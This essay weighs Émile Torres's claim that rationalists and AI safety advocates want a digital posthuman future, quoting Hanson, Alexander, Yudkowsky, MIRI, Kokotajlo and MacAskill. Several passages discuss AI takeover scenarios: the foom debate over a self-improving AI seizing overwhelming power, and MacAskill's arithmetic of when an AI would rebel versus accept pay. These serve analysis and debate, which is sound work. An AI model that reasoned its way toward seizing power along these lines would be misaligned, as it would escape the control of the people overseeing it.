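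His deeper worry is about where competition would lead after that. He asks readers to imagine a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to feed, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive their children to football. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with machines, because machines are cheaper. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, and the customers are now trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Every step is profitable and the economy keeps growing, but it no longer benefits anyone.

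Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy and associates it with the philosopher Nick Land, who he thinks would welcome it. Alexander considers it a dystopia and sees ems as a step toward it, since they are workers who have already lost their bodies and the ordinary means of having children.

The next stage would be to edit the ems' minds. Hanson expects people to find small changes to an em's brain that work like psychiatric drugs, and suggests that many productive ems would accept one that suppressed their sexuality. Alexander points out that an employer could also apply a permanent stimulant, without worrying about side effects on a body, or take control of the part of the brain that produces pleasure. Such changes might leave a worker unable to want anything except the next task.

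Hanson expects slavery to be rare in the em world, partly because he sees little point in enslaving somebody who will work for subsistence wages anyway. Alexander replies that a person whose boss controls their feelings of reward is worse off than a slave. It wouldn't help if 99 workers in a hundred refused to have their feelings adjusted, since a firm could copy the one who accepted.

Alexander's review suggests he might accept some versions of this future. He thinks the Ascended Economy might be morally neutral if its workers were unconscious or permanently blissful, and that some humans could live off their investments in comfortable enclaves. He ranks that outcome slightly below a future with a friendly AI, but "much better than we have any right to expect". He is resigned to it because he fears that most of the alternatives are worse, which is very different from wanting an em economy.

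He also thought that Hanson had the order of events wrong. Hanson acknowledged that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, but he preferred the much longer estimate implied by his informal conversations with experts. Alexander complained that Hanson hadn't asked a single neuroscientist for a similar estimate of when emulation would arrive, and had relied on a few enthusiastic futurists. Hanson also cited a study to show that more funding speeds up research only a little, but Alexander found that the study was about government spending on agriculture.

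Alexander added that inventors seldom succeed by copying biology. The Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings, and car makers never built an artificial muscle. Researchers had been struggling for years to simulate a nematode, a worm with only a few neurons, and a $1.3 billion project to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had become a famous failure. Events since 2016 have supported his point, because AI has advanced enormously and no laboratory has yet emulated even the worm.

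Others in the community were also uneasy. Alexander mentions a song by the rationalist writer Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts, starts to wonder about philosophy on the job, and is terminated for it. In a comment on the review, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the AI forecast *AI 2027*, pointed out that ems, some with modified and unethical values, would eventually build superintelligent AI while competing fiercely with one another. He called it "a gloomy scenario".

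### The argument over which would come first

Alexander was continuing a dispute that Hanson and Yudkowsky had begun in 2008 in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the exchange as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is the sound of something taking off suddenly.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would also get better at improving it, so each gain would bring the next one sooner. He thought a single project might go from modest abilities to overwhelming power in weeks or less. He cited human evolution as a precedent, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain had given one species control of the planet.

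Hanson drew his precedents from economic history. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow far faster, but no single village or factory had taken over the world, because useful ideas leak out and people trade. He thought that intelligence, too, would improve through many small innovations across many firms. He expected emulations to cause the next big acceleration, and expected it to be fast but shared among many competitors.

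Yudkowsky feared that one firm would outgrow the rest of the world, while Hanson expected something closer to the whole economy growing together. For example, a firm that produces one ten-thousandth of the world's output might learn to double its production every month. If everybody else's output stays the same, the firm is producing more than the rest of the world combined by the fourteenth month. If everybody else learns the same method and doubles at the same rate, the world economy becomes about 16,000 times larger in those fourteen months, and the firm still has one ten-thousandth of it.

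Hanson and Alexander did not persuade each other. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that a local intelligence explosion "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander admitted that this offended him a little, and he thought such an explosion was no stranger than Hanson's own claim that civilisation would pass from humans to ems within a year or two.

Critics who present Hanson as the voice of people who fear AI are quoting someone who has argued for years that those people are mistaken. One of the central concerns of many AI safety advocates is the kind of takeover that Yudkowsky described, and Hanson has been a prominent opponent of that view since 2008. By 2023 he was arguing in Quillette against a halt to AI development, while Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite one.

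But the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about what would happen, so it is weaker evidence of what their readers wanted. A reader could agree with Yudkowsky that AI will arrive first and still think an em economy would have been good. Alexander's review is more useful because he criticises Hanson's values as well as his forecast.

### What a survey would have to ask

The views of a few well-known writers do not show what thousands of people think. Torres quotes a remark by Zoe Cremer, a critic of effective altruism, that surveys in the community sometimes ask members for their IQ, but cites no survey that asked whether they would welcome an economy of ems. The 520 responses to Alexander's review cannot replace such a survey, since people comment when they have something to dispute, and many of the commenters argued about how fast computers will improve.

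A useful survey would need to ask about the three stances separately. Suppose that, of 1,000 rationalists surveyed, 600 say wages will probably fall to subsistence if emulation comes first, only 80 say this would be good, and 500 say governments should prevent it. A headline that 60% of rationalists foresee an em economy would be accurate, but readers could easily think that 60% want one.

Asking people whether they would upload themselves wouldn't show whether Hanson speaks for them. A dying woman who wants to go on living in a computer would say yes, but she might still be horrified by a million copied lawyers. Even a well-worded poll would mainly attract the keenest readers of the blog that ran it, so it would be weak evidence about the views of an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and has never read Overcoming Bias.

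### Whether a movement answers for the ideas it hosts

Torres could reply that a movement is responsible for the ideas it accommodates, even if most of its members don't share them. Torres argues similarly about racism and eugenics at the end of the Truthdig essay, granting that some effective altruists and longtermists reject such views but saying that "some of the most influential and respected members" express, promote or at least tolerate them.

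Much of this is true. Rationalists gave Hanson readers and admiration, and a research institute at Oxford gave him an affiliation that journalists often mentioned. People who lend someone prestige should be willing to say which of his ideas they reject. The reply would also be fair if rationalists asked outsiders to judge them by Hanson's successes and ignore everything else he wrote.

Expressing an idea, promoting it and tolerating it are different things. Hanson expressed a favourable view of the em world. Alexander promoted the book but criticised the future it describes. The institute that published Hanson's side of the 2008 debate included Yudkowsky's in the same volume. To show that a movement promoted an em economy as a goal, a critic would need evidence such as a grant to bring one about or an organisation's statement that it wanted one.

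Torres's argument about racism also relies on a lack of objections. They write that there was "not a peep" of complaint from effective altruists or longtermists when Singer defended killing some severely disabled infants. Whether or not that is accurate, the argument doesn't apply to ems, because Alexander and Kokotajlo objected publicly under their own names.

Transhumanists also disagreed with each other. RationalWiki's editors cite a debate between Hanson and James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, about Hanson's 1994 essay. According to Gleiberman, Hughes urged the movement in 2002 to give up its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must make new technologies safe and distribute them fairly. The em economy Hanson forecasts depends on governments doing very little, so a transhumanist who followed Hughes's advice would have tried to prevent it.

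A passage by MacAskill, which Torres quotes in the same Truthdig essay, is better evidence of a connection between effective altruism and copied workers. MacAskill worries in *What We Owe the Future* that technological progress could stall if there are too few researchers. One remedy he considers is to have machines do the work, which would let us increase the number of "people" in research "as easily as we currently scale up production of the latest iPhone". Torres describes this as replacing the human workforce with sentient machines.

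The quoted words suggest that cheap copying of workers appeals to a leading effective altruist, who could see its appeal without sharing Hanson's approval of the em world. But "sentient" is Torres's word, and MacAskill puts "people" in quotation marks, which leaves open whether the machines would be conscious. He wants the research done, and software could do it without feeling anything. He also doesn't say in the passage that the machines would compete for pay or live at subsistence, or that a world full of them would be good for its own sake.

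## What AI safety advocates say they want, and how critics quote them

Torres relies on Eliezer Yudkowsky more than on anyone else to show what AI safety advocates want. Yudkowsky plainly endorses a digital future in some of his remarks. Others are about how far he would go to stop AI, or what he would give up in a situation he doesn't think we are in. Torres also draws on Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and Toby Ord, but has much less to quote from them.

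### Yudkowsky's trade-off

In July 2025, Torres quoted Yudkowsky in Tech Policy Press on what he would do if "sacrificing all of humanity" were the only way, and a certain one, to produce godlike superintelligences that still cared about each other and had fun. Yudkowsky said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." Torres listed him among people whose views "aim to supplant the human species".

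Torres used the remark again that October, in a Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Soares. This time Torres added that Yudkowsky denies this is "the trade-off we are faced with", a denial the July article had not mentioned.

Torres says Yudkowsky was talking to Daniel Faggella, who held the "Worthy Successor" symposium. The source is probably *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview with Yudkowsky on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory. Its title refers to a much less drastic plan, in which people enhance themselves as a safer route to AGI.

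Yudkowsky's remark shows that he values a universe of caring, happy superintelligences above the survival of humanity, which most people probably do not. It does not show that he wants humanity to end. Similarly, a woman might say, "If selling the house were the only way to pay for my daughter's operation, and the operation was sure to work, I'd sell it." She values her daughter's health above the house, but a neighbour who reports that she wants to sell the house has misunderstood her.

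Torres's paraphrases go further than the quotation. In the October review, Torres writes that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade, but Yudkowsky's word was "ultimately". Torres later writes that Yudkowsky would even sacrifice all of humanity to bring about utopia, and leaves out both conditions. Torres also claims that Yudkowsky and Soares don't actually care whether our species goes extinct. But Yudkowsky called the exchange a sacrifice and a trade-off, words people don't use about giving up something they consider worthless.

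Yudkowsky made a remark to the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram in late 2024 that supports Torres better, because it has no unusual conditions attached. He said he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." So his main objection to the AI that companies are building now is that it would be a bad successor. An AI safety advocate who wanted *Homo sapiens* to continue for its own sake would not put it that way.

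Critics have also quoted a post by Yudkowsky. According to the Taipei Times (2023), a Twitter user asked him that March how many people could be allowed to die to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. He replied that there only had to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population". As long as that was true, there was "still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the post.

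The answer is shocking, and it fits Torres's fear that people who expect a utopia will accept terrible means. But it is poor evidence that he wants digital successors, since the survivors he had in mind would need bodies to reproduce.

### Beings of light, and the Earth as a park

The clearest endorsement comes from another conversation, which Torres quotes at length in the Truthdig review. Yudkowsky pictures a happy future of "beings of light having lots of fun" inside a computing fabric that runs on the Sun's power. Torres takes these beings to be posthumans living in computer simulations, and the sentence is hard to read any other way. Yudkowsky is describing what he hopes for, not making a forecast or working through a hypothetical, so by the stance check Torres is right. However, Yudkowsky doesn't mention the beings working for a living.

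Yudkowsky's next sentence is harder to interpret. He says that perhaps there is enough "real sentiment in people" that you just "clear all the humans off the Earth" and turn the whole planet into a park. Torres takes this to mean that our species would be sidelined and ultimately eliminated.

The words probably come from a question-and-answer session that followed his 2023 appearance on the podcast Bankless. *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A* contains the phrase "so that the earth is still a park after", which suggests he went on to talk about preserving the planet. A reader warned that the transcript was "extremely error-laden", so the recording is a safer source for the exact wording.

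Making the Earth a nature reserve without people wouldn't have to mean killing them. Yudkowsky's mention of sentiment suggests that they would leave because they were fond of the Earth. A little earlier, he had said that he could see the case for letting an existing person choose "eternal youth and no brain upgrades", and that person would still be around somewhere. But he had also asked whether humans in their present form should be around, and whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways", and he did not sound as if the loss of *Homo sapiens* would sadden him for long.

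His comments about children explain how the species might dwindle without anybody dying. He said he had basic moral questions about whether people should have human children if they could have transhuman ones, and compared choosing a human child to deliberately having a "very crippled child". Torres summarises the remark accurately and calls it deeply offensive. If everybody alive today stayed young forever and nobody had another ordinary child, the number of ordinary humans could only fall, as people had accidents or decided to accept the upgrades after all. Torres's term "terminal extinction" covers this slow decline as well as a massacre, although most people would judge the two very differently. Transhuman children might also have bodies, so the comparison is better evidence of his view of enhancement than of his view of uploading.

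Yudkowsky then said that this "was always the point" for everyone who had spent a long time in the field. This is one of the few remarks in which an AI safety advocate claims to speak for others. Torres reports it as a statement about everyone in the AI safety camp, but Yudkowsky's description leaves out the many people who joined the field recently. The remark is also only Yudkowsky's account of what his colleagues think. Torres cuts some words just before it, so readers can't be sure how much of the preceding passage Yudkowsky meant by "this".

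### Soares, and building superintelligence later

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence. According to Arc, they call in their book for a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research. Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent, and Soares puts them above 95 per cent. Soares compares the situation to a car careening toward a cliff, when people would shout at the driver to stop rather than discuss "gravity risk".

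Torres complains that Yudkowsky and Soares object to how AI is being developed without telling readers that they still want the future it could bring. The best evidence for this complaint is a footnote in a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. According to the footnote, never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". MIRI wants humanity to build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely".

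This is the organisation's published position, so Torres doesn't have to infer it from what one member said on a podcast. Torres is right that these two campaigners against superintelligence hope someone will eventually build it, and that a reader could finish a book with that title believing they never want it built.

Torres overstates the case in saying that the authors want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", since MIRI says "someday". The authors are also less secretive about this than Torres suggests. Torres quotes them as writing that the problem of aligning a superintelligence "is possible to solve in principle", which would be pointless to say if they thought such a machine should never exist. The book's opening statement of its argument also limits the prediction to superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding.

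The footnote is about superintelligence and doesn't mention uploading or posthumans. People could ask a safe superintelligence to cure cancer and then go on living in their bodies. Torres connects superintelligence to posthumans by arguing that it would end our species whether or not we could control it. An uncontrolled superintelligence would kill us, and the owners of a controlled one would use it to create posthumans, who would displace us.

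The first half of the dilemma is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves. The second half depends on who controls the machine and what they want. Yudkowsky's remarks about beings of light would be a good reason to worry if he alone controlled it, but voters or parliaments in control could order it to leave *Homo sapiens* alone. Torres's prediction that posthumans would displace us anyway doesn't show what the builders want.

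Torres also doubts that anyone could control such a machine, which is their most direct disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. The review quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the search for a permanent guarantee of safety to the search for a perpetual motion machine. An AI that keeps rewriting its own code would need to be safe after every revision. But physicists rule out perpetual motion because it breaks well-established laws, and Torres cites no law that an aligned AI would break. If Yampolskiy is right, MIRI's condition will never be met, and its position would in practice amount to the permanent ban that Torres favours.

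Torres has less evidence about Soares than about Yudkowsky. The review quotes the book and the MIRI report, for which both men share responsibility, and then three conversations in which only Yudkowsky speaks. On this evidence, Torres attributes a "deeply anti-human worldview" to both men. Nothing in the review shows that Soares would make Yudkowsky's trade or that he wants to leave the Earth as a park, though the two probably agree about a good deal, since they wrote a book together and run the same institute.

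### Kokotajlo, Alexander and rule by AI

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the race to superintelligence ends with an AI takeover and human extinction, or with a few people holding extreme power. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Foster, in *Automating Humanity's Doom*, describes as a blueprint for their best case. Foster adds that they still think the world is heading for the disaster in *AI 2027*. Because *AI 2027* is a forecast, a critic describing what Kokotajlo hopes for should instead quote *AI 2040*, which contains his recommendation.

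Torres did so in October 2026. In Torres's summary, people in the scenario willingly hand over all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" superintelligences, which then build a utopia and extend it into space. Many readers would reject such a future, and Torres has good reason to criticise it. But a plan to hand over power is not by itself a plan to replace anyone, because biological people could live under AI rulers for centuries without uploading.

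Torres recognises the difference and begins the article by asking whether such visions involve replacement or disempowerment. Will Solfiac, a critic of Plan A, wrote that it was shocking how many AI safety people "actually prefer human disempowerment (via AI utopia)" to ordinary human progress. He was responding to an open letter in which Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate.

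In that letter Alexander contrasts two visions. In the first, scientists get the time and resources to solve the alignment problem, and humanity enters the future with confidence. In the second, governments ban smarter-than-human AI forever, which he says would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres concludes that Alexander thinks our only option is a superintelligence that turns "those who want to be transformed" into digital super-beings.

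Alexander clearly thinks that never building superintelligence would be a terrible loss. Torres added the digital super-beings, which the quoted passage does not mention. Torres considers Alexander a pro-extinctionist like Yudkowsky, but the summary limits the transformation to people who want it. If Alexander holds that view, people who prefer their bodies would keep them, and Torres's case again depends on predicting that posthumans would not tolerate those people for long.

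Torres also asks who agreed to Plan A, an objection that does not depend on the plan's position on uploading. Torres says that approximately all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want a superintelligence or any other digital posthumanity to take over, and calls the TESCREAL community a tiny fraction of the population with far too much influence. As an example of the community's optimism, Torres says that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, hinted to the comedian Jon Stewart that people would eventually come round, and that Stewart flatly rejected the idea.

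Torres cites no poll for the figure of 8.3 billion opponents, which includes people who have never thought about the question. Still, Kokotajlo's utopia begins with humanity willingly giving up power, so even a large minority who refused would be a serious problem for it. Torres thinks the plan's supporters have not worked out how the transition would go.

Torres and Kokotajlo were friends when Kokotajlo was a graduate student at Chapel Hill, as Torres told journalists in November 2026. Torres may well know what Kokotajlo hoped for as a student, but Kokotajlo has since published a great deal about AI, including many warnings. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez introduces his prediction that superintelligent systems would convert car factories to build robots and create a robot economy within months. Quoting only that prediction could make him seem to welcome what he predicts.

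### Ord, MacAskill and Karnofsky

In the same October article, Torres refers to the "glorious" promises of a posthuman paradise in which uploaded minds flit about the universe. The word links to the phrase "vast and glorious" in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The phrase describes something only as very large and very good, but a reader who doesn't follow the link could easily think that Ord was praising a universe of uploads.

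Torres could have made a stronger case by citing other passages in the book. Ord argues that reaching our full potential would probably mean becoming something beyond today's humanity, and that keeping humanity as it is forever could waste most of that potential. He is endorsing posthumanity here, but people could become posthuman by editing their genes as well as by uploading their minds. He also recommends that humanity make itself safe and then reflect for a long time before choosing a future.

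At the 2023 Truthdig event, Torres explained the utilitarian idea behind the TESCREAL bundle as "the more the better", whether the thing of value is happiness or jazz concerts. William MacAskill similarly argues in *What We Owe the Future* that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, provided that future people are well enough off. On this view, a larger civilisation of miserable people would be worse, so "more is better" would be an unfair summary. He does endorse a very large population, and creating digital people would take the fewest resources, but the argument applies equally to biological humans on other planets.

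In a more recent interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill discusses how people might live peacefully alongside superintelligent AI. He recommends training such systems to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them.

These proposals fit together. Suppose an AI could work for us and be sure of earning 10 units of whatever it values, or try to seize power and have an even chance of getting 100 units or nothing. If every unit matters equally to it, the attempt is worth 50 on average, so it rebels. If the first 10 units matter a great deal and the rest hardly at all, the attempt is worth little more than 5, so it prefers to work. But the AI has to believe that we will pay, so the contract has to be credible. Paying only a subsistence wage would undermine the plan, because the AI would have little to lose by rebelling.

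MacAskill's proposal is a version of the coexistence view, which Torres considers hopeless. Even if it is, someone who wanted AI to replace us would have no reason to design contracts between AI systems and humans.

A 2021 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, comes closest of these texts to Hanson's subject. Karnofsky imagines digital people much like us, perhaps made by simulating human brains, and considers what would follow if anyone could copy them and run them at different speeds. He expects enormous productivity and very fast growth. He concludes that a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that its initial setup might determine which. He therefore wants people to be very patient and to protect the basic rights of digital people.

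By the stance check, Karnofsky's essay is a forecast combined with a warning. He doesn't say everyone should become digital, or that a future in which nobody did would be wrong. But he clearly thinks a well-run digital world could be much better than ours, and his essay offers no support to readers who find the idea repellent.

The table sorts the statements by what they say about digital posthumanity.

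| Statement | Digital posthumanity | Whose view it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky on beings of light | Endorses it | His own and, he says, that of people long in the field |
| Yudkowsky's trade-off | Accepts it in place of humanity, under conditions he says don't hold | His own |
| Yudkowsky on transhuman children | Allows it; endorses enhancement | His own |
| Yudkowsky's deleted post | Concerns how many deaths to accept to stop AI | His own |
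| MIRI's 2024 report | Allows it; endorses safe superintelligence | MIRI's |
| Plan A, in Torres's summary | Allows it; endorses rule by trustworthy AI | Its authors' |
| Ord in *The Precipice* | Allows it; endorses going beyond present humanity | His own |
| MacAskill on population | Allows it; endorses a larger civilisation if lives are good | His own |
| Karnofsky on digital people | Allows it, with warnings | His own |

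### One vision and two camps

At the 2023 Truthdig event, Torres said accelerationists and doomers share a vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Gebru called utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin".

This claim is coherent, and simple arithmetic shows how two people with the same goal could end up on opposite sides. Suppose both score a future in which AGI works and humanity becomes digital at 100, a future without AGI at 10, and extinction at 0. One thinks AGI built today would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and the other thinks the chance is 95%. A third person also thinks it is 95%, but dislikes the digital future and scores it at only 8.

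| Person | Score for a safe digital future | Chance that AGI built today kills everyone | Average score if built today | Build it today? | Build it once it is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | 100 | 5% | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Doomer who wants a digital future | 100 | 95% | 5 | No | Yes |
| Doomer who does not | 8 | 95% | 0.4 | No | No |

The first two people want the same thing but disagree about everything in public, while the last two could support the same campaign despite wanting different things. So Torres is right that a campaign against AGI doesn't show that its members reject a digital future, but it doesn't show that they want one either. Asking the two doomers whether they would build AGI if it were safe would tell them apart. MIRI has answered yes, which is why its footnote is better evidence than anything in its public campaign, although a yes doesn't show what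 the safe AGI would be for.

Torres is an example of the third person. In the Truthdig review, Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone by default, but doesn't think we are close to building one. Torres wants a permanent ban and says the group Stop AI does too. Neither Torres nor a member of Stop AI who shares Torres's reasons is hoping for digital posthumans. Torres could reply that they don't consider themselves part of AI safety, which they define as the effort to make superintelligence controllable. In that case, the claim about one vision applies to people who want to build a safe superintelligence, and is much weaker for the many others who campaign to prevent an AI catastrophe.

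At the 2023 event, Gebru gave another reason to doubt that the two camps cover everyone. She said that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was "not in that bundle" and had shown no interest in existential risk until he talked to the physicist Max Tegmark and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". She also said that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, came from outside the bundle, and described a merger between deep-learning researchers and TESCREAL believers at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. She presented this as an account of how an ideology spreads. But she quoted neither man on digital people, and he could have come to share the believers' fear of AI without sharing their hopes.

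Gebru's evidence for treating the movements as one bundle was mostly that their members go to the same conferences, take part in one another's movements and share funders. She described a cycle in which wealthy men in the bundle fund a laboratory, panic when somebody else gains control of it, and found a rival to save humanity. DeepMind was followed by OpenAI, and OpenAI by Anthropic. If her account is correct, it explains a lot about the race to build AGI. But the founders she described act out of a wish for control, which they could have whatever they thought about uploading.

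She also conceded that the "real" part of TESCREAL, meaning rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, "does not have to be transhumanist", although longtermists seemed very much like transhumanists to her. The acronym tends to obscure this concession. She found a habit of maximising some kind of utility in all seven movements. A movement can maximise utility by buying bednets, so this habit is a much weaker link than a shared vision of becoming digital.

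### What Torres remembers

Torres, who was well placed to know what writers on existential risk believed, offers their own experience as evidence for the shared vision. In the November 2026 appeal to journalists, they say that they have met many of the field's leading figures and that a 2023 survey ranked Torres as the sixth most prolific contributor to the literature on existential risk.

At the 2023 event, Torres recalled conversations among longtermists about how to get powerful people to take superintelligence seriously. They had struggled to persuade scientists such as Hinton and Bengio that it would lead either to a utopia in which people live forever and colonise space, or to annihilation. This testimony is useful because the conversations were private. It suggests that members of Torres's circle saw the utopia as the natural alternative to disaster rather than as an embarrassing side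 interest of Bostrom's.

It also confirms that the two scientists weren't members. Torres was trying to convert them.

Torres acknowledged at the event that they had not explored "every little nook and cranny" of the community, and had perhaps been oblivious to how common racist and ableist attitudes were in it. Someone who missed those attitudes for years could also have missed people who quietly disliked the idea of becoming digital. Torres's descriptions of their own commitment also vary a little. In 2023 they said they had been "somewhat enthusiastic" about the techno-utopian vision, while in 2026 they said they had believed what they were describing. These statements are compatible, but if a member who published so much was only somewhat enthusiastic, others may have been less so.

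Sirius, who has spent time among transhumanists, also doubts how popular the grandest version is. Introducing an interview with Torres in the magazine Mindplex, Sirius suspected that even many of its transhumanist readers would find the wilder projections far-fetched.

### Premises and beliefs

In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan makes the most useful objection to inferring a shared goal from overlap. Brennan distinguishes what people believe from the premises behind the conversations they are having, and says that Torres is rarely careful enough to make this distinction.

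Brennan explains the TESCREAL label with an analogy to American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on very little, both think that citizens should elect their leaders, that people may criticise those in charge, and that the same laws should apply to everyone. To explain these shared beliefs, you would tell the peasant about liberal democracy. Brennan thinks the label can help confused outsiders in the same way, because people in Silicon Valley share a worldview that they rarely state and often don't notice.

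According to Brennan, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not special or unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI is one of the most important technologies for determining what happens, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

The first three are claims of fact, and someone could accept all of them and dread the outcome. For example, a parent who believes that AI will soon do everything people do and transform the world within a decade has good reason to campaign against it. Only the fourth is about what should happen. That goal is shared, and it is important to Torres's case, but the descendants who settle the stars could be biological. Critics therefore still need evidence of what each person they include thinks about digital people.

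People can also discuss how something should be done without wanting it done. A vegetarian may argue with farmers about the best way to house pigs, since the farmers will keep pigs anyway. Similarly, a researcher at an AI safety conference may discuss how to protect the rights of digital minds because she thinks companies will make them, even though she would rather they didn't. A critic who saw only the title of her talk would probably assume she wanted digital minds to be made.

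Overlapping membership is a poor guide too. At a conference of 75 people, 25 might be transhumanists and effective altruists, 25 effective altruists and longtermists, and 25 longtermists and transhumanists. Each movement would have 50 members and share half of them with each of the others. An observer might reasonably call the movements a bundle, even though nobody belongs to all three and a third of the people aren't transhumanists.

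Nobody knows how closely the real movements resemble this conference. Brennan says it isn't uncommon for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI while rejecting transhumanism, but gives no figures. Brennan also describes people who accept the argument about AI risk but deny that a universe with more, worse-off people could be better than one with fewer, better-off people. People with that view would have no reason to fill the universe with digital minds just because there is room.

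Brennan, one of Torres's best-informed opponents, is not always careful about the distinction either. Near the end of the essay, Brennan writes that TESCREALists "usually have a very concrete vision of the future they want", with interstellar colonisation, immortality and "nonhuman minds that transcend their creators". This is close to what Torres says, and it describes a whole group by its most ambitious members, which Brennan criticises Torres for doing.

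Brennan's essay describes the disagreement in two ways. On climate change and AI, Brennan says that Torres and longtermists disagree about facts, such as whether AI might drive us extinct within thirty years, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Later, Brennan says the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". The second description fits Torres better, because Torres accepts that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone and objects mainly to the future that Yudkowsky wants if that doesn't happen.

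In a TESCREAL FAQ published around the same time as Brennan's essay, Torres answered the complaint about lumping people together. Torres denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one or more letters of the acronym is a TESCREAList. They wrote that some effective altruists don't care about AGI or longtermism and work only on global poverty or animal welfare, and that these people would not count.

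This is a fair clarification, but it doesn't address Brennan's example, an effective altruist who does care about AGI but rejects transhumanism. Torres's later definition of a TESCREAList, as someone who accepts the worldview, would exclude that person. But in the Truthdig review, Torres still includes them by saying that "everyone in the AI safety camp" has been fighting for a glorious transhumanist future.
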